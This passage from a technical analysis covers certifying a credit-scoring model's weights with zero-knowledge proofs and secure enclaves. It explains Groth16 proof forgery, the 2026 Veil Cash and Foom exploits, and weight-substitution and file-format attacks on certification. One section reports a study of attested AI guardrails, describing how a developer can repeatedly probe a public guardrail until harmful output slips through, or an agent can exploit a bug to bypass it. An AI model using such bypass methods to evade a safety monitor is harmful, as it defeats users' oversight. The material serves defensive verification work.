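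Groth takes each value's coefficients in the left, right and output brackets of the R1CS constraints and collects them into polynomials. For value number i, the polynomial uᵢ records its coefficients in the left brackets, with one evaluation point for each constraint. In the same way, vᵢ covers the right brackets and wᵢ the outputs. Setup evaluates all three at the secret point τ and combines them:

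Pᵢ = β·uᵢ(τ) + α·vᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ)

Setup publishes a fixed group element G raised to the power Pᵢ, not Pᵢ itself. Computing this power is easy, but recovering Pᵢ from it is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. A *pairing*, written e, lets a verifier multiply two exponents without learning either, because e(Gᵃ, Hᵇ) = e(G, H)ᵃᵇ, where H is a fixed element of a second group.

Apart from a description of the groups, the verifier needs only these elements:

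- H^γ and H^δ
- e(G^α, H^β)
- G^(Pᵢ/γ) for the constant 1 and for each public value

For the private values, setup publishes G^(Pᵢ/δ) instead, and those elements go only into the proving key. A proof consists of three group elements with exponents A, B and C, and the verifier accepts if

A·B = α·β + (the sum of aᵢPᵢ over the constant and the public values) + C·δ

where aᵢ is the value itself, such as a score of 9.

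### Two models with one key

The result in this part is not in Groth's paper, but it follows from his formulas. Take the same layer, with the applicant's three inputs private and the two outputs public:

(3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ + 2) × 1 = y₁

(−x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃ + 4) × 1 = y₂

Let L₁ be the polynomial that equals 1 at the first constraint's evaluation point and 0 at the second's, and let L₂ be the one that equals 0 at the first and 1 at the second. The input x₂ has coefficients −2 and 5 in the left brackets and appears nowhere else, so its P is β(−2L₁ + 5L₂), with L₁ and L₂ evaluated at τ. The constant 1 has coefficients 2 and 4 in the left brackets (the offsets) and 1 in both right brackets, so its P is β(2L₁ + 4L₂) + α.

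This is easy to check with small numbers. Let the evaluation points be 1 and 2, and let τ = 5, α = 2 and β = 3. Then L₁ = −3 and L₂ = 4. Suppose the firm has a second model that differs from the first only in treating missed payments more harshly, with a weight of −5 in the score instead of −2.

| Value | P | First model | Harsher model | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β(b₁L₁ + b₂L₂) + α | 32 | 32 | Verification key |
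| y₁ | L₁ | −3 | −3 | Verification key |
| y₂ | L₂ | 4 | 4 | Verification key |
| x₁ | β(W₁₁L₁ + W₂₁L₂) | −39 | −39 | Proving key |
| x₂ | β(W₁₂L₁ + W₂₂L₂) | 78 | 105 | Proving key |
| x₃ | β(W₁₃L₁ + W₂₃L₂) | 33 | 33 | Proving key |

The only entry that differs is in the proving key. None of the three entries in the verification key contains W, and that key's other elements depend only on α, β, γ and δ. So if setup uses the same secret values for both, two models with different weights W and equal offsets b have the same verification key.

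Proofs from each model also pass verification against that shared key. With the random masking terms set to zero, the first model gives our applicant outputs of 9 and 44, and the equation is 151 × 4 = 6 + 181 + 417. The harsher model gives −3 and 44, and the equation is 187 × 4 = 6 + 217 + 525. Both equations hold, so the bank would accept either score.

This remains true with the bureau's commitment to the applicant's file, because the weights still multiply private inputs. It also remains true for a deeper network, because the values passed between layers are private too. A public input does make a difference. In the first version of the loan model, income was public, so its weight of 3 would enter the verification key, although the weights on missed payments and debt would not. A compiler can also put a weight next to a public value if it solves one constraint for a private value and substitutes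 the result elsewhere. For any particular circuit, someone has to check the compiled constraints to see which weights enter the key.

Groth16's verification key also protects the firm's secrets because it does not depend on weights supplied as private inputs. A rival cannot use it to test a guess at the weights, even with unlimited computing power, but the bank cannot use it to confirm them either. Halo2's key lets both the bank and a rival confirm the weights.

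### The setup ceremony

The way the keys were produced binds a Groth16 proof to particular weights. If an honest setup ran on the first model's circuit and everyone involved then discarded the secret numbers, soundness guarantees that only proofs for that circuit pass. The bank therefore needs evidence that the setup happened this way, which the key alone does not provide.

Developers usually split the setup among many people in a two-phase *ceremony*. *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, a post by the proof-system auditing firm zkSecurity, describes the steps in snarkjs, a common tool for the setup.

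1. In phase 1, called Powers of Tau, participants take turns to mix in random numbers. The result fixes α, β and τ, and any circuit up to a certain size can reuse it.
2. The tool combines the phase 1 output with one circuit to make a first version of the keys. At this point γ and δ are both placeholders, equal to 1.
3. In phase 2, participants again take turns. Each multiplies δ by a secret random number and leaves γ alone.
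4. The developer exports the verification key.

Each phase is safe if at least one participant was honest and destroyed their number.

Phase 1 is shared, so using the same secret setup values for two circuits is close to normal practice. Two circuits of the same size that start from one phase 1 file have the same α, β, γ and τ. If the firm ran phase 2 separately for its two models, their verification keys would differ only in H^δ, which is random and independent of the weights. A bank could not tell from a new key whether the firm had changed the model or just repeated phase 2.

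A transcript of the ceremony can settle the matter, for someone who also has the circuit. Phase 1 publishes powers of τ, alone and multiplied by α or β, all as exponents of G. Each Pᵢ is a weighted sum of those exponents, and the weights in the sum come from the circuit's coefficients. A checker can therefore compute G^(Pᵢ) for every value without knowing any secret. The element in the finished proving key should be the same thing divided by δ, and a pairing tests this:

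e(G^(Pᵢ/δ), H^δ) = e(G^(Pᵢ), H)

In the example, a checker who expected the first model would compute an element for x₂ with 78 in the exponent. If the firm had run setup on the harsher model, the corresponding element in the proving key would have 105 in the exponent, and the test would fail. The same kind of test, applied between successive contributions, shows that each participant used the same number to rescale δ as to rescale the private elements.

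The checker needs the proving key and every coefficient in the circuit, including W. Both are public for Bionetta, but the scoring firm will not hand over either. The bank could instead take part in phase 2, which would assure it that no one else knows δ. It still would not know which circuit the elements came from. The firm would also be taking a risk, because a participant who receives those elements can use the pairing test to check guesses at the weights. For x₂ in the small layer, the participant would have to guess only two weights at a time.

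Groth's paper gives the method for forging proofs with the secret numbers, because a proof system is zero-knowledge only if an algorithm holding the secrets can imitate proofs without a witness. The imitations have exactly the same distribution as real proofs, so the bank could not tell them apart. When γ is 1, as in snarkjs, δ alone is enough to forge a proof. The forger copies α and β from the verification key as A and B, so that A·B cancels α·β, and chooses C so that C·δ cancels the public part. To claim outputs of 9 and 44 for an applicant who does not exist, the forger sets C·δ to −181, and the equation becomes 6 = 6 + 181 − 181. A firm that kept δ could also build a second proving key, for other weights, that fits the bank's existing verification key.

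### Veil Cash and Foom

Two cryptocurrency projects lost control of their funds in February 2026 because their developers had skipped phase 2. Both used Groth16 through snarkjs, and γ and δ still had their placeholder value of 1 in both deployed keys. Anyone could look up that value, so attackers didn't need to steal a secret. According to zkSecurity, these were the first two known exploits against live zero-knowledge circuits, and neither involved a flaw in a circuit or in Groth16's mathematics.

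Veil Cash ran a privacy pool in which users deposited 0.1 ETH and later withdrew it by proving they had made a deposit, without revealing which one. An attacker withdrew 29 times without depositing anything and took 2.9 ETH, then worth about $5,700. DefiLlama dates the attack to 20–21 February. The contract rejects a second withdrawal with the same serial number, so the attacker invented 29 serial numbers and computed a new C for each. The summary that opens zkSecurity's post puts the loss at 5 ETH, but the withdrawals detailed later in the post total 2.9 ETH, so the 5 is probably a slip for "$5K". *The Unfinished Proof*, from the cryptocurrency-theft site Rekt, adds that Veil's older pools held about 4.5 ETH in all, that the security firm Decurity rescued what the attacker had not taken, and that the attacker later returned the rest.

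Foom, a lottery on the Ethereum and Base networks, had the same fault and held much more money. Within days, outsiders used forged proofs to take more than 99.9% of the tokens in its contracts. Foom confirmed the cause in a statement that the exchange MEXC reprinted, explaining that without the circuit-specific step, the two parameters "remain set to the same default value".

zkSecurity has the most direct account of who took the tokens, because one of its staff, known as Duha, emptied the Base contract to protect it. Another well-meaning hacker did the same on Ethereum. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) treats the event as a theft and reports that Foom had not commented. But Cointelegraph's *White Hat Hacker Recovers 80% of $2.26M Stolen in Foom Cash Exploit* reports that Foom paid Duha a $320,000 bounty, which fits a rescue better.

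Estimates of the sum range from about $1.4 million to $2.26 million. zkSecurity gives both $1.4 million and $1.5 million, QuillAudits' figures add up to $1.6 million, and MEXC's *'Upgraded Tornado Cash' Foom.Cash faces almost $2.3M loss in exploit* (2026) gives the highest figure, $2.26 million. The estimates seem to differ because they price the tokens differently, since zkSecurity's counts for Ethereum and Base total about 24.3 trillion tokens, the same as MEXC's. By those counts, 81% of the tokens were on Ethereum. Cointelegraph's summary also reports that 81%, or $1.84 million, was recovered, but it credits the recovery to Duha on Base. That looks like a mix-up, and zkSecurity's later post, *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* (2026), puts the Base rescue at only around $500,000.

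Anyone could have found this fault by checking whether two elements of the verification key were equal. After the incidents, the security firm Dedaub searched many Ethereum-compatible networks for keys with that defect and found none protecting significant sums. The bank can run the same check on the scoring firm's key in seconds. The check would not detect a δ that one person had kept, or a setup run on the harsher model, because the key looks normal in both cases. Someone has to compare the proving key with the circuit to rule out the harsher model, and that person will see the weights.

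## Certifying the weights by building the circuit inside an enclave

An enclave could make sure that setup runs on the right circuit without showing anyone the firm's weights. It could read the checkpoint, build the circuit and keys from it, and sign a statement covering all of them. The bank would then rely on a chip maker and published software, instead of the scoring firm, to know which weights the circuit contains.

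### The assumption behind model commitments

Papers on verifiable inference often take the commitment to the model as given. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) replaces the full proof with spot checks. The server commits to every intermediate value of a run, and the client picks a random path of neurons from the output back to the input. At each neuron on the path, the client recomputes the value from the model's true weights. Those weights come from a second commitment in a public repository, and the protocol assumes that this commitment was computed correctly at the end of training.

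That assumption matters for detecting *fairwashing*, one of the paper's intended uses. In fairwashing, a provider shows auditors an unbiased model but runs a biased one on customers. If the provider commits to the biased model under the audited model's name, every later check will pass.

Other proposals differ in who commits to the weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the provider publishes the commitment, and the verifier accepts whenever some set of weights opens it and gives the claimed output. In the loan case, weights of zero with offsets of 9 and 44 could meet that condition, and every applicant would get the same score. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) relies on a trusted registrar to fix the commitment. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), setup takes the weights and architecture and returns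 the two keys, and later proofs show that a model with the same weight hash produced an output. A client who did not run setup still needs a reason to believe that the hash belongs to the named model.

The gap between the checkpoint and the quantised weights also remains. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on verifying the answers of commercial model services, points out that full zero-knowledge proofs cover a fixed-point or integer surrogate of the model. Even an honest registrar can commit correctly to quantised weights without showing which checkpoint they came from.

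### The protocol

No published system appears to certify a circuit with constant weights by building it in an enclave. The protocol below combines separately published parts, and no one seems to have benchmarked the whole. The enclave's software is open source, so anyone can compute the measurement it should have. The firm supplies the checkpoint and the bank supplies a nonce.

1. The enclave copies the checkpoint into its protected memory and hashes that copy.
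2. It quantises the weights by a published rule.
3. It writes the quantised weights into a circuit template as constants and compiles the circuit.
4. It runs setup. With Halo2, it loads the shared public parameters and derives both keys from them. Groth16 also needs new secret numbers, which cause problems of their own.
5. It hashes the conversion rule, the quantised weights, the compiled circuit, the setup parameters and the verification key.
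6. It joins all six hashes in a fixed order, with the nonce and a label for the operation, and hashes the result into the report data.
7. It outputs the verification key, the list of hashes and the attestation report.

The last hash is necessary because the report data holds only 64 bytes. Six SHA-256 hashes take up 192. With h₁ to h₆ for the six hashes, the enclave computes

report data = SHA512(label ‖ nonce ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄ ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆)

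which is exactly 64 bytes long. The list travels beside the report, and anyone can recompute the SHA-512 value from it.

Step 1 hashes the copy in memory because the machine's operator controls the disk and could swap the file after the enclave hashed it. For the same reason, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a framework for attesting operations on language models, measures inputs only once they are in protected memory. Its reports also include a challenge and the name of the operation. The name stops a firm from passing off a report about one operation as a report about another.

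The bank checks the certificate once. It verifies the signatures and the enclave's measurement, recomputes the 64 bytes from the list, and confirms that the last hash on the list matches the verification key it received. It also compares the checkpoint hash with the one its risk team recorded in the spring. If the risk team recorded nothing and the firm supplies the hash now, the comparison is worthless. If everything matches, the bank stores the key.

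From then on, the bank only needs to run VERIFY, the ordinary check of each proof against the stored key. This check doesn't involve an enclave, and the firm can make its proofs on any machine. When the firm retrains its model, the bank can refuse the new key until it comes with a new certificate.

*FlashProve-Next* makes two objections to attestation. Attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys, firmware and resistance to side channels, and it ties a service to particular confidential GPUs, which rules out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The second objection applies to services that answer every query inside an enclave. It matters little here because the enclave only converts and compiles, which an ordinary processor can do. The first still holds, although the bank has to trust the vendor for one build per model rather than for every answer.

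### The loan layer in the enclave

The six weights of the loan layer have been whole numbers so far. Suppose they came from a checkpoint with fractional weights, and that the rule is to multiply by 2^ρ with ρ = 2 and round to the nearest whole number:

| | Income | Missed payments | Debt | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in the checkpoint | 0.7 | −0.45 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Score, quantised | 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
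| Loss, in the checkpoint | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Loss, quantised | −1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The applicant's data are already whole numbers and need no scaling, so the circuit's outputs are four times the checkpoint's. A score of 9 in the circuit represents 2.25.

The enclave's list then has these entries:

| Hashed item | In this case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The file with 0.7, −0.45 and the rest | The bank can't connect the key to the model its risk team examined |
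| Conversion rule | ρ = 2, nearest whole number, how to round ties | The firm can choose a precision that changes the model |
| Quantised weights | The six weights and two offsets as whole numbers | Nobody can link tests of the quantised model to the certificate |
| Circuit | The two constraints for the layer, plus the check on the credit file | An auditor can't match the circuit file to the certificate and confirm that the check is there |
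| Setup parameters | The file from a shared ceremony | The firm can supply parameters whose secret it knows, and forge proofs |
| Verification key | The data the bank will use | The certificate does not apply to any particular proofs |

The quantised weights are the only item whose omission would not help a cheating firm, because the circuit already contains them. The bank would still want the entry, for a reason explained below.

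Even an honest firm could badly distort the model through the conversion rule. At ρ = 0, the weights for the score become 1, 0 and 0, so the score ignores missed payments and debt and depends on income alone. The offset of 0.5 is then a tie. Python's built-in rounding function turns it into 0 and C's turns it into 1, so "round to the nearest whole number" is an incomplete rule. In *PAL\*M*, the enclave's software contains a fixed set of conversion functions, and the evidence includes hashes of the chosen function's identifier and of its settings. A program that supports a single rule with fixed settings could omit this entry, because the measurement would already cover it. Some quantisation methods also choose their scales by running sample data through the model, and the sample then belongs on the list too.

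### From checkpoint to quantised weights

The link between the checkpoint and the quantised weights depends more on the enclave's code than on the hashes. Suppose a careless developer writes a program that hashes the checkpoint and then reads quantised weights from a file the firm prepared earlier. The firm supplies the checkpoint the risk team examined, but the file contains the quantised weights of the harsher model, whose weight for missed payments is −5. The certificate then contains correct hashes of the checkpoint and the harsher weights, and a key that fits the harsher circuit. Every comparison succeeds, and the applicant scores −3 instead of 9.

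Two hashes in the same report show only that the same software wrote both. To know that one set of weights came from the other, the bank, or somebody it trusts, has to read the source code behind the measurement and check that the program computes the second set from the first.

Even a correct conversion can change a decision. For this applicant the checkpoint gives

0.7 × 10 − 0.45 × 4 − 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 = 2.7

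or 10.8 on the circuit's scale. The circuit gives 9. With the bank's cut-off still at 10, the model that the risk team examined would approve the loan and the certified circuit refuses it. The certificate is accurate all the same, since the enclave applied the published rule to the right file.

The firm has a related problem if its everyday service runs the checkpoint in floating point, because the service returns 10.8 and the firm can't prove that score with this circuit. *FlashProve-Next* describes the same problem in large language models, where the production software and the integer model diverge on long sequences and near ties, so an honest provider can't produce a proof.

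Raising the precision to ρ = 20 would reduce the difference between the checkpoint and the circuit to less than 0.00002 on this applicant, and both would approve the loan. Small errors can build up in many more places in a large network, so the risk team should test the quantised weights as well as the checkpoint. The hash of the quantised weights is worth keeping in the certificate because the team can check it against the hash of the weights they tested.

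### Published versions of the conversion step

Chantasantitam and colleagues have timed something close to steps 1 and 2. Their evidence for a conversion covers the original model, the converted model, the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the settings and the type of conversion. They quantised Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The job took 813 seconds with the measurements and 774 seconds without them in the same virtual machine. Hashing accounted for 28 of the extra 39 seconds, and producing the attestation took less than one. The comparison leaves out any slowdown from TDX itself, because both runs used it.

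For the bank, hashing and attestation would therefore add little to the computation needed for a certificate. Most of that computation would probably go to compiling the circuit and running setup, neither of which *PAL\*M* does.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a program that checks a protocol's messages for possible attacks. Under their assumptions, which excluded side channels and physical attacks, the host could not alter the inputs, replay an old response or change the enclave's software without the verifier noticing. Because such a model covers only the exchange of messages, it would not reveal a bug in the code that rounds the weights.

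*PAL\*M* can attest that two different kinds of hash came from the same dataset. An enclave could do the same for a checkpoint. This would help a bank that has recorded the wrong kind of hash, for example because its risk team hashed the weights after saving them in another file format. The enclave would load both files, confirm that they contain the same weights and sign the pair of hashes.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect the conversion to an evaluation. Their design has three protocols:

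- PREPARE quantises the model in an enclave and attests to the hashes of the original and the quantised version.
- ATTESTABLEAUDIT runs an auditor's code and test data on the quantised model and publishes the result with an attestation.
- INFERENCE checks that the model it loads has the hash in the earlier attestations, and stops if it doesn't. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

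The attestations go into a public log, where a user can look up the chain behind an answer.

The paper's text and pseudocode differ on what the audit attestation covers, and the text describes the safer version. In the text, the attestation binds the model and the audit to the result. In the pseudocode, the enclave attests only to the model and the audit and publishes the result separately, so the attestation lacks a hash of the result. If a developer followed the pseudocode literally, the result would be unsigned, and an operator could replace a poor score with a better one.

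Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three benchmarks of 500 prompts each, covering multiple-choice questions, summarisation and toxic prompts. The three CPU set-ups ran the model quantised to 4 bits, while the GPU ran it at 16 bits.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
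| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

By the paper's own prices, the enclave prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The introduction and conclusion give 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12 for the GPU). Most of the difference comes from running the language model on a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave doubled the CPU's price per token, mainly because it needed a larger machine. With the same number of cores, it reduced speed by only about 10%. The paper estimates that a version with confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

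These figures are for running the model, and a circuit certificate needs only the conversion, so none of them applies directly. The paper gives no timing for PREPARE. The 813 seconds from *PAL\*M* is a better guide, although it comes from different hardware and a different quantisation method.

Schnabl and colleagues argue that a provider can deploy the full model and treat an audit of the quantised one as a valid approximation. The attestation supports only part of this claim, since it shows where the quantised model came from but not how closely it behaves like the original. Accuracy in the enclave was 7.5 percentage points lower than on the GPU, which they attribute to both precision and the amount of text the model could take in. In a separate test outside the enclave, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions were much closer, with 56.2% and 57.5% accuracy on the answers that the test program could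 read. The bank doesn't need the approximation argument if the auditor tests the same integers, with the same arithmetic, that the circuit uses.

### Chaining later statements to the model

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that runs a language model in an enclave so that several parties can ask questions about one another's private documents. At startup, the enclave hashes the model's weights and signs the digest, which took between 58 and 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each later statement about an answer includes the signed statements about the model and the inputs. If anyone changes the model or an input, the statements that depend on it no longer verify.

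The digest covers the weights as the enclave loaded them, including a small add-on trained to stop the model from revealing private text. The system does not attest how these weights relate to an earlier checkpoint, so it has no counterpart to PREPARE. For private data such as a database, the paper again assumes a correct commitment, which the owner has already published for verifiers to compare with the attested hash.

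A circuit certificate would need a chain of the same kind, with the proof as its last link. The proof verifies under a key, the certificate lists that key beside the checkpoint's hash, and the hash matches the risk team's record. If an auditor has tested the quantised weights in an enclave, their hash can link the audit report to the chain. The main difference from the systems of Duddu and He and of Schnabl and colleagues is that the enclave here produces only the certificate, whereas in those systems an enclave has to produce every answer.

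Duddu and He also reduce the time spent signing. The enclave creates a signing key in its own memory, the hardware attests to that key once, and the enclave signs later statements with it. In one of their applications, separate hardware attestations added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, while the in-memory key added 0.003% to 0.005%. A firm that certifies one model a quarter would save about a second each time, but it would have to protect another secret, since anyone who stole the in-memory key could sign false certificates. A firm with hundreds of regional models would do better to use another of the paper's ideas. The enclave arranges the lists of hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one, and a single hardware report covers them all.

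### When the weights are secret

The enclave is mostly a convenience if the weights are public, as in Bionetta, because anyone can repeat the build. If the weights are secret, nobody outside the firm can repeat the build, so the certificate may be the only evidence a bank gets.

PREPARE shows how to deliver a secret checkpoint to an enclave on somebody else's machine. The enclave generates a key pair and attests to the public key. The firm checks the attestation report and uses that key to encrypt the checkpoint, which only the enclave can decrypt. The enclave encrypts the quantised model before returning it to the firm. In a circuit build, it must also encrypt the compiled circuit and the proving key, because both reveal the weights. The bank receives only the verification key, the list of hashes and the report.

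The firm could avoid the delivery problem by hosting the enclave itself. It would then learn nothing new by breaking into the enclave, but a dishonest firm would have physical access to the hardware meant to prevent it from cheating, and some attacks that extract attestation keys require such access. The bank would be better off with a neutral cloud company as the host.

The hashes in the certificate can also reveal the weights. Duddu and He write in an appendix that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them, but that holds only for values nobody can guess. A rival can test a guess at the weights against the published hash, as with an unblinded Halo2 key. The usual remedy is a *salt*, a random number that the enclave hashes together with the private value. The paper mentions salts for its Merkle trees. The enclave could publish SHA256(salt ‖ h₁) in place of h₁ and give the salt to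 the bank. The bank already has h₁ from the spring, so it can repeat the calculation, but an outsider without the salt can't test a guess.

Salts add little protection if the firm uses Halo2 without blinding and the verification key is public, because an outsider can test guesses of the weights against the key instead. They make more sense with Groth16, whose verification key reveals nothing about weights that multiply private values.

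If the firm rented computing power for its proofs, it would have to keep the proving key inside an enclave on the rented machines. Those machines would need enough protected memory to run the prover, which used 40 GB for the pruned ResNet-20. An attacker who broke into the proving enclave could steal the weights but could not prove a false score.

### Running a Groth16 setup in the enclave

The bank depends even more on the certificate with Groth16, because two models with different weights can have the same verification key. The enclave's signed list is the bank's evidence that the key came from the right circuit.

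Besides the weights, the enclave has to protect the secret numbers used in Groth16's setup. In the simplest design, it draws all of these numbers, computes the keys and then erases the numbers. Anyone who reads them before they are erased can forge a proof of any score for any applicant. The firm has every reason to keep its weights from leaking, but a dishonest firm might want the setup numbers to leak, because it could use them to give the bank forged proofs. The bank would see no sign of the leak, since the certificate would still be genuine.

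Starting from an existing Powers of Tau file reduces the risk only a little, because the enclave would still generate δ, and knowing δ can be enough to forge a proof. Sharing phase 2 among several participants is safer, but a firm whose weights are easy to guess will not want outsiders to take part.

A second enclave from a different chip maker could take part instead. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the steps of an audit on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to trust, but they note that one broken enclave is enough to leak the model. This risk is smaller in a Groth16 setup because the second enclave needs only the elements it rescales, not the checkpoint. An attacker who broke into it could test guesses at the weights but could not read them.

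The two reports must be linked. The first enclave's report certifies the checkpoint, the circuit and that enclave's version of the keys. The second enclave's report lists the hashes of the keys it received and of the keys it produced. The second enclave must also prove that it rescaled the keys consistently, or run measured code that the bank trusts to do so. If the second report left out the keys received, the firm could give the second enclave keys from the harsher model and show the bank two genuine but unrelated reports.

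Halo2 avoids this problem because the build creates no new setup secret. An attacker who could read all the enclave's memory would get the weights but nothing that helps forge a proof. That makes Halo2 the simpler choice for a bank that checks a few thousand loans a year. But a firm that supplies a national credit bureau has reason to accept the more complicated Groth16 setup, since millions of Halo2 proofs could reveal its weights.

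## What must hold for the certificate to be believed: code, run time and freshness

For the disputed loan, the bank now has a certificate whose signatures and hashes all match, and a proof that passes under the certified key. Its lawyer wants to write that checkpoint C, the one the risk team examined in the spring, gave output y on input x. That conclusion depends on eight premises:

1. A genuine chip produced the attestation report, and nobody has stolen its attestation key.
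2. The chip's firmware is current and has no known hole that lets the host into the enclave.
3. The measurement in the report matches code that somebody competent has reviewed.
4. That code behaved as written throughout the build.
5. The signed hashes cover every link from the checkpoint to the verification key.
6. The bank's reference value for C comes from a source it has reason to trust.
7. The proof system is sound, and the circuit computes what it should.
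8. The proof covers the response that the firm actually delivered.

Even with all eight, the lawyer should write "the quantised form of checkpoint C", since rounding alone can turn an approval into a refusal.

If a premise is false, the conclusion may still happen to be true, but the bank no longer has grounds for it. In each case below, all the bank's other checks pass:

| False premise | What could happen |
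|---|---|
| 1 | The firm forges a report that pairs C's hash with the harsher model's key |
| 2 | The host changes a weight in the enclave's memory during the build |
| 3 | The program hashes C and then reads its weights from another file |
| 4 | An attacker exploits a bug to swap the weights after the program hashes them |
| 5 | The list omits the conversion rule, and the firm rounds at ρ = 0 |
| 6 | The firm supplies the harsher checkpoint's hash as the one from the spring |
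| 7 | The circuit lacks a constraint on the score, so the firm can prove any score |
| 8 | The firm proves a score of 9 and sends the bank a letter with −3 |

The bank would need premises 7 and 8 even without an enclave, because the proof depends on them. Any method of naming a checkpoint needs premise 6. The enclave adds premises 1 to 5. If the bank gave each premise a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 8%, compared with 2% for premises 7 and 8 alone. In return, the bank gets a stronger conclusion, because the proof alone does not cover C.

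If any of the first five premises fails, a Halo2 proof still establishes its own statement, and the bank still knows that every proof under one key used the same weights. With Groth16, if the enclave ran the setup, an attacker who broke into it could also have copied the setup secrets, which would make premise 7 false too.

### A measurement identifies code without judging it

A program can match its expected measurement and still do its job badly. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) study an example in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a program that screens an AI agent's answers, and users have to trust the developer's claim that one is running. In their system, an Amazon Nitro enclave loads and measures an open-source guardrail, then loads the developer's private agent as secret data. For each answer, the enclave produces a fresh report containing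 a hash of the user's request and the answer.

To test the system, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code, a random byte of the report, or the answer. Verification failed in all 210 attempts. Running inside the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each report took about a tenth of a second to produce.

The evidence was therefore hard to tamper with, but the guardrail was much less reliable. One of the two that Jin and colleagues tried, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples in a standard set, and only 59% of its alarms were correct. They warn that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety. Besides ordinary errors, they describe two ways to defeat the guardrail. A malicious developer can test against it repeatedly, since its code is public, until a harmful answer gets through. The agent, which the enclave never measured,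 might also exploit a bug in the measured program to bypass the guardrail. Their remedy for the second attack is to accept only agents made of plain prompts that cannot execute. They rely on a wider community to judge the choice of guardrail, because few users will read the code.

In the bank's case, the conversion program corresponds to the guardrail, and the checkpoint to the agent. Like the agent, the checkpoint arrives after the measurement, from a party that may want to cheat. Because the rounding rule is public, a dishonest firm can train weights that lie just past a rounding boundary. At ρ = 2, a weight of −0.62 becomes −2 and a weight of −0.63 becomes −3. With enough such weights, a checkpoint could pass a fairness test that its quantised form would fail.

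A more direct attack uses the file format. Many machine-learning tools save checkpoints in Python's pickle format, which can run code when the file is loaded. A firm could hide code in its checkpoint to change the circuit from inside the enclave. The conversion program should accept only a format that holds plain numbers.

An audit of a real enclave service found problems of both kinds. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries in enclaves, so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, should be unable to read the messages. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Its audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), lists models stored as pickle files and a way to compromise the virtual machines by injecting environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The firm's *What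 we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives "Never trust data outside your measurement" as its first lesson. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta addressed every issue before release.

A circuit build could easily have the same weakness. If the conversion program read ρ from an environment variable and left it off the signed list, the host could set ρ to 0 without changing the measurement.

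### Reproducible builds and the compiler

A review of the source code helps the bank only if that source produced the program in the enclave. With a *reproducible build*, the same source and tools always give the same file, byte for byte. A reviewer can therefore read the source, rebuild the program and check that its measurement matches the one in the report.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) lists three requirements for a reproducible build: the reviewer must be able to obtain and run all the build tools, the build environment must be deterministic, and the reviewer needs about as much computing power as the original builder. A small conversion program could meet these requirements, but a whole virtual machine with an operating system and graphics drivers is much harder to reproduce. Trail of Bits reported that Meta's image was not reproducible,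 which hindered outside review. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that examined the WhatsApp feature, concluded that full transparency would require every file and binary to be open source and covered by attestation.

An *attestable build* is an alternative for software whose source must stay secret. In *Attestable Audit*'s (2026) version, an enclave hashes the source and the build settings, builds the program, and signs both hashes together with the new program's measurement. A verifier can then connect the program to source code that only an auditor has seen. The enclave's build software must be open source and reproducible, or at least available as public binaries, because otherwise nobody can tell what it does. Each release of *Kettle* (2026), a tool for attestable builds, is reproducible for this reason.

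A reproducible build of the conversion program is better for the bank than an attestable build, which would make premise 3 depend on premise 1. One stolen attestation key could then be enough to fake both the certificate and the evidence about the conversion program.

Neither kind of build checks the compiler. If a compiler inserts a fault, everyone who rebuilds the program with it gets the same faulty file, and the measurements agree. Many other people use the ordinary compiler that builds the conversion program and might notice a fault, but far fewer use the circuit compiler, which runs inside the enclave and turns the weights into constraints.

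If the circuit compiler drops the constraint on the score, the honest prover still computes 9, so a test that compares outputs finds nothing wrong, but a dishonest prover can claim any number. A reviewer therefore has to try to prove false outputs as well as true ones. The reviewer doesn't need to see the firm's weights for this, and can run the published program on an invented checkpoint and read the resulting circuit. That would not catch code written to misbehave only on one particular checkpoint, so somebody also has to read the source. Intel and AMD do not review their customers' programs, so the bank, a regulator or an industry body would have to pay for the work.

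### Who supplies the reference values

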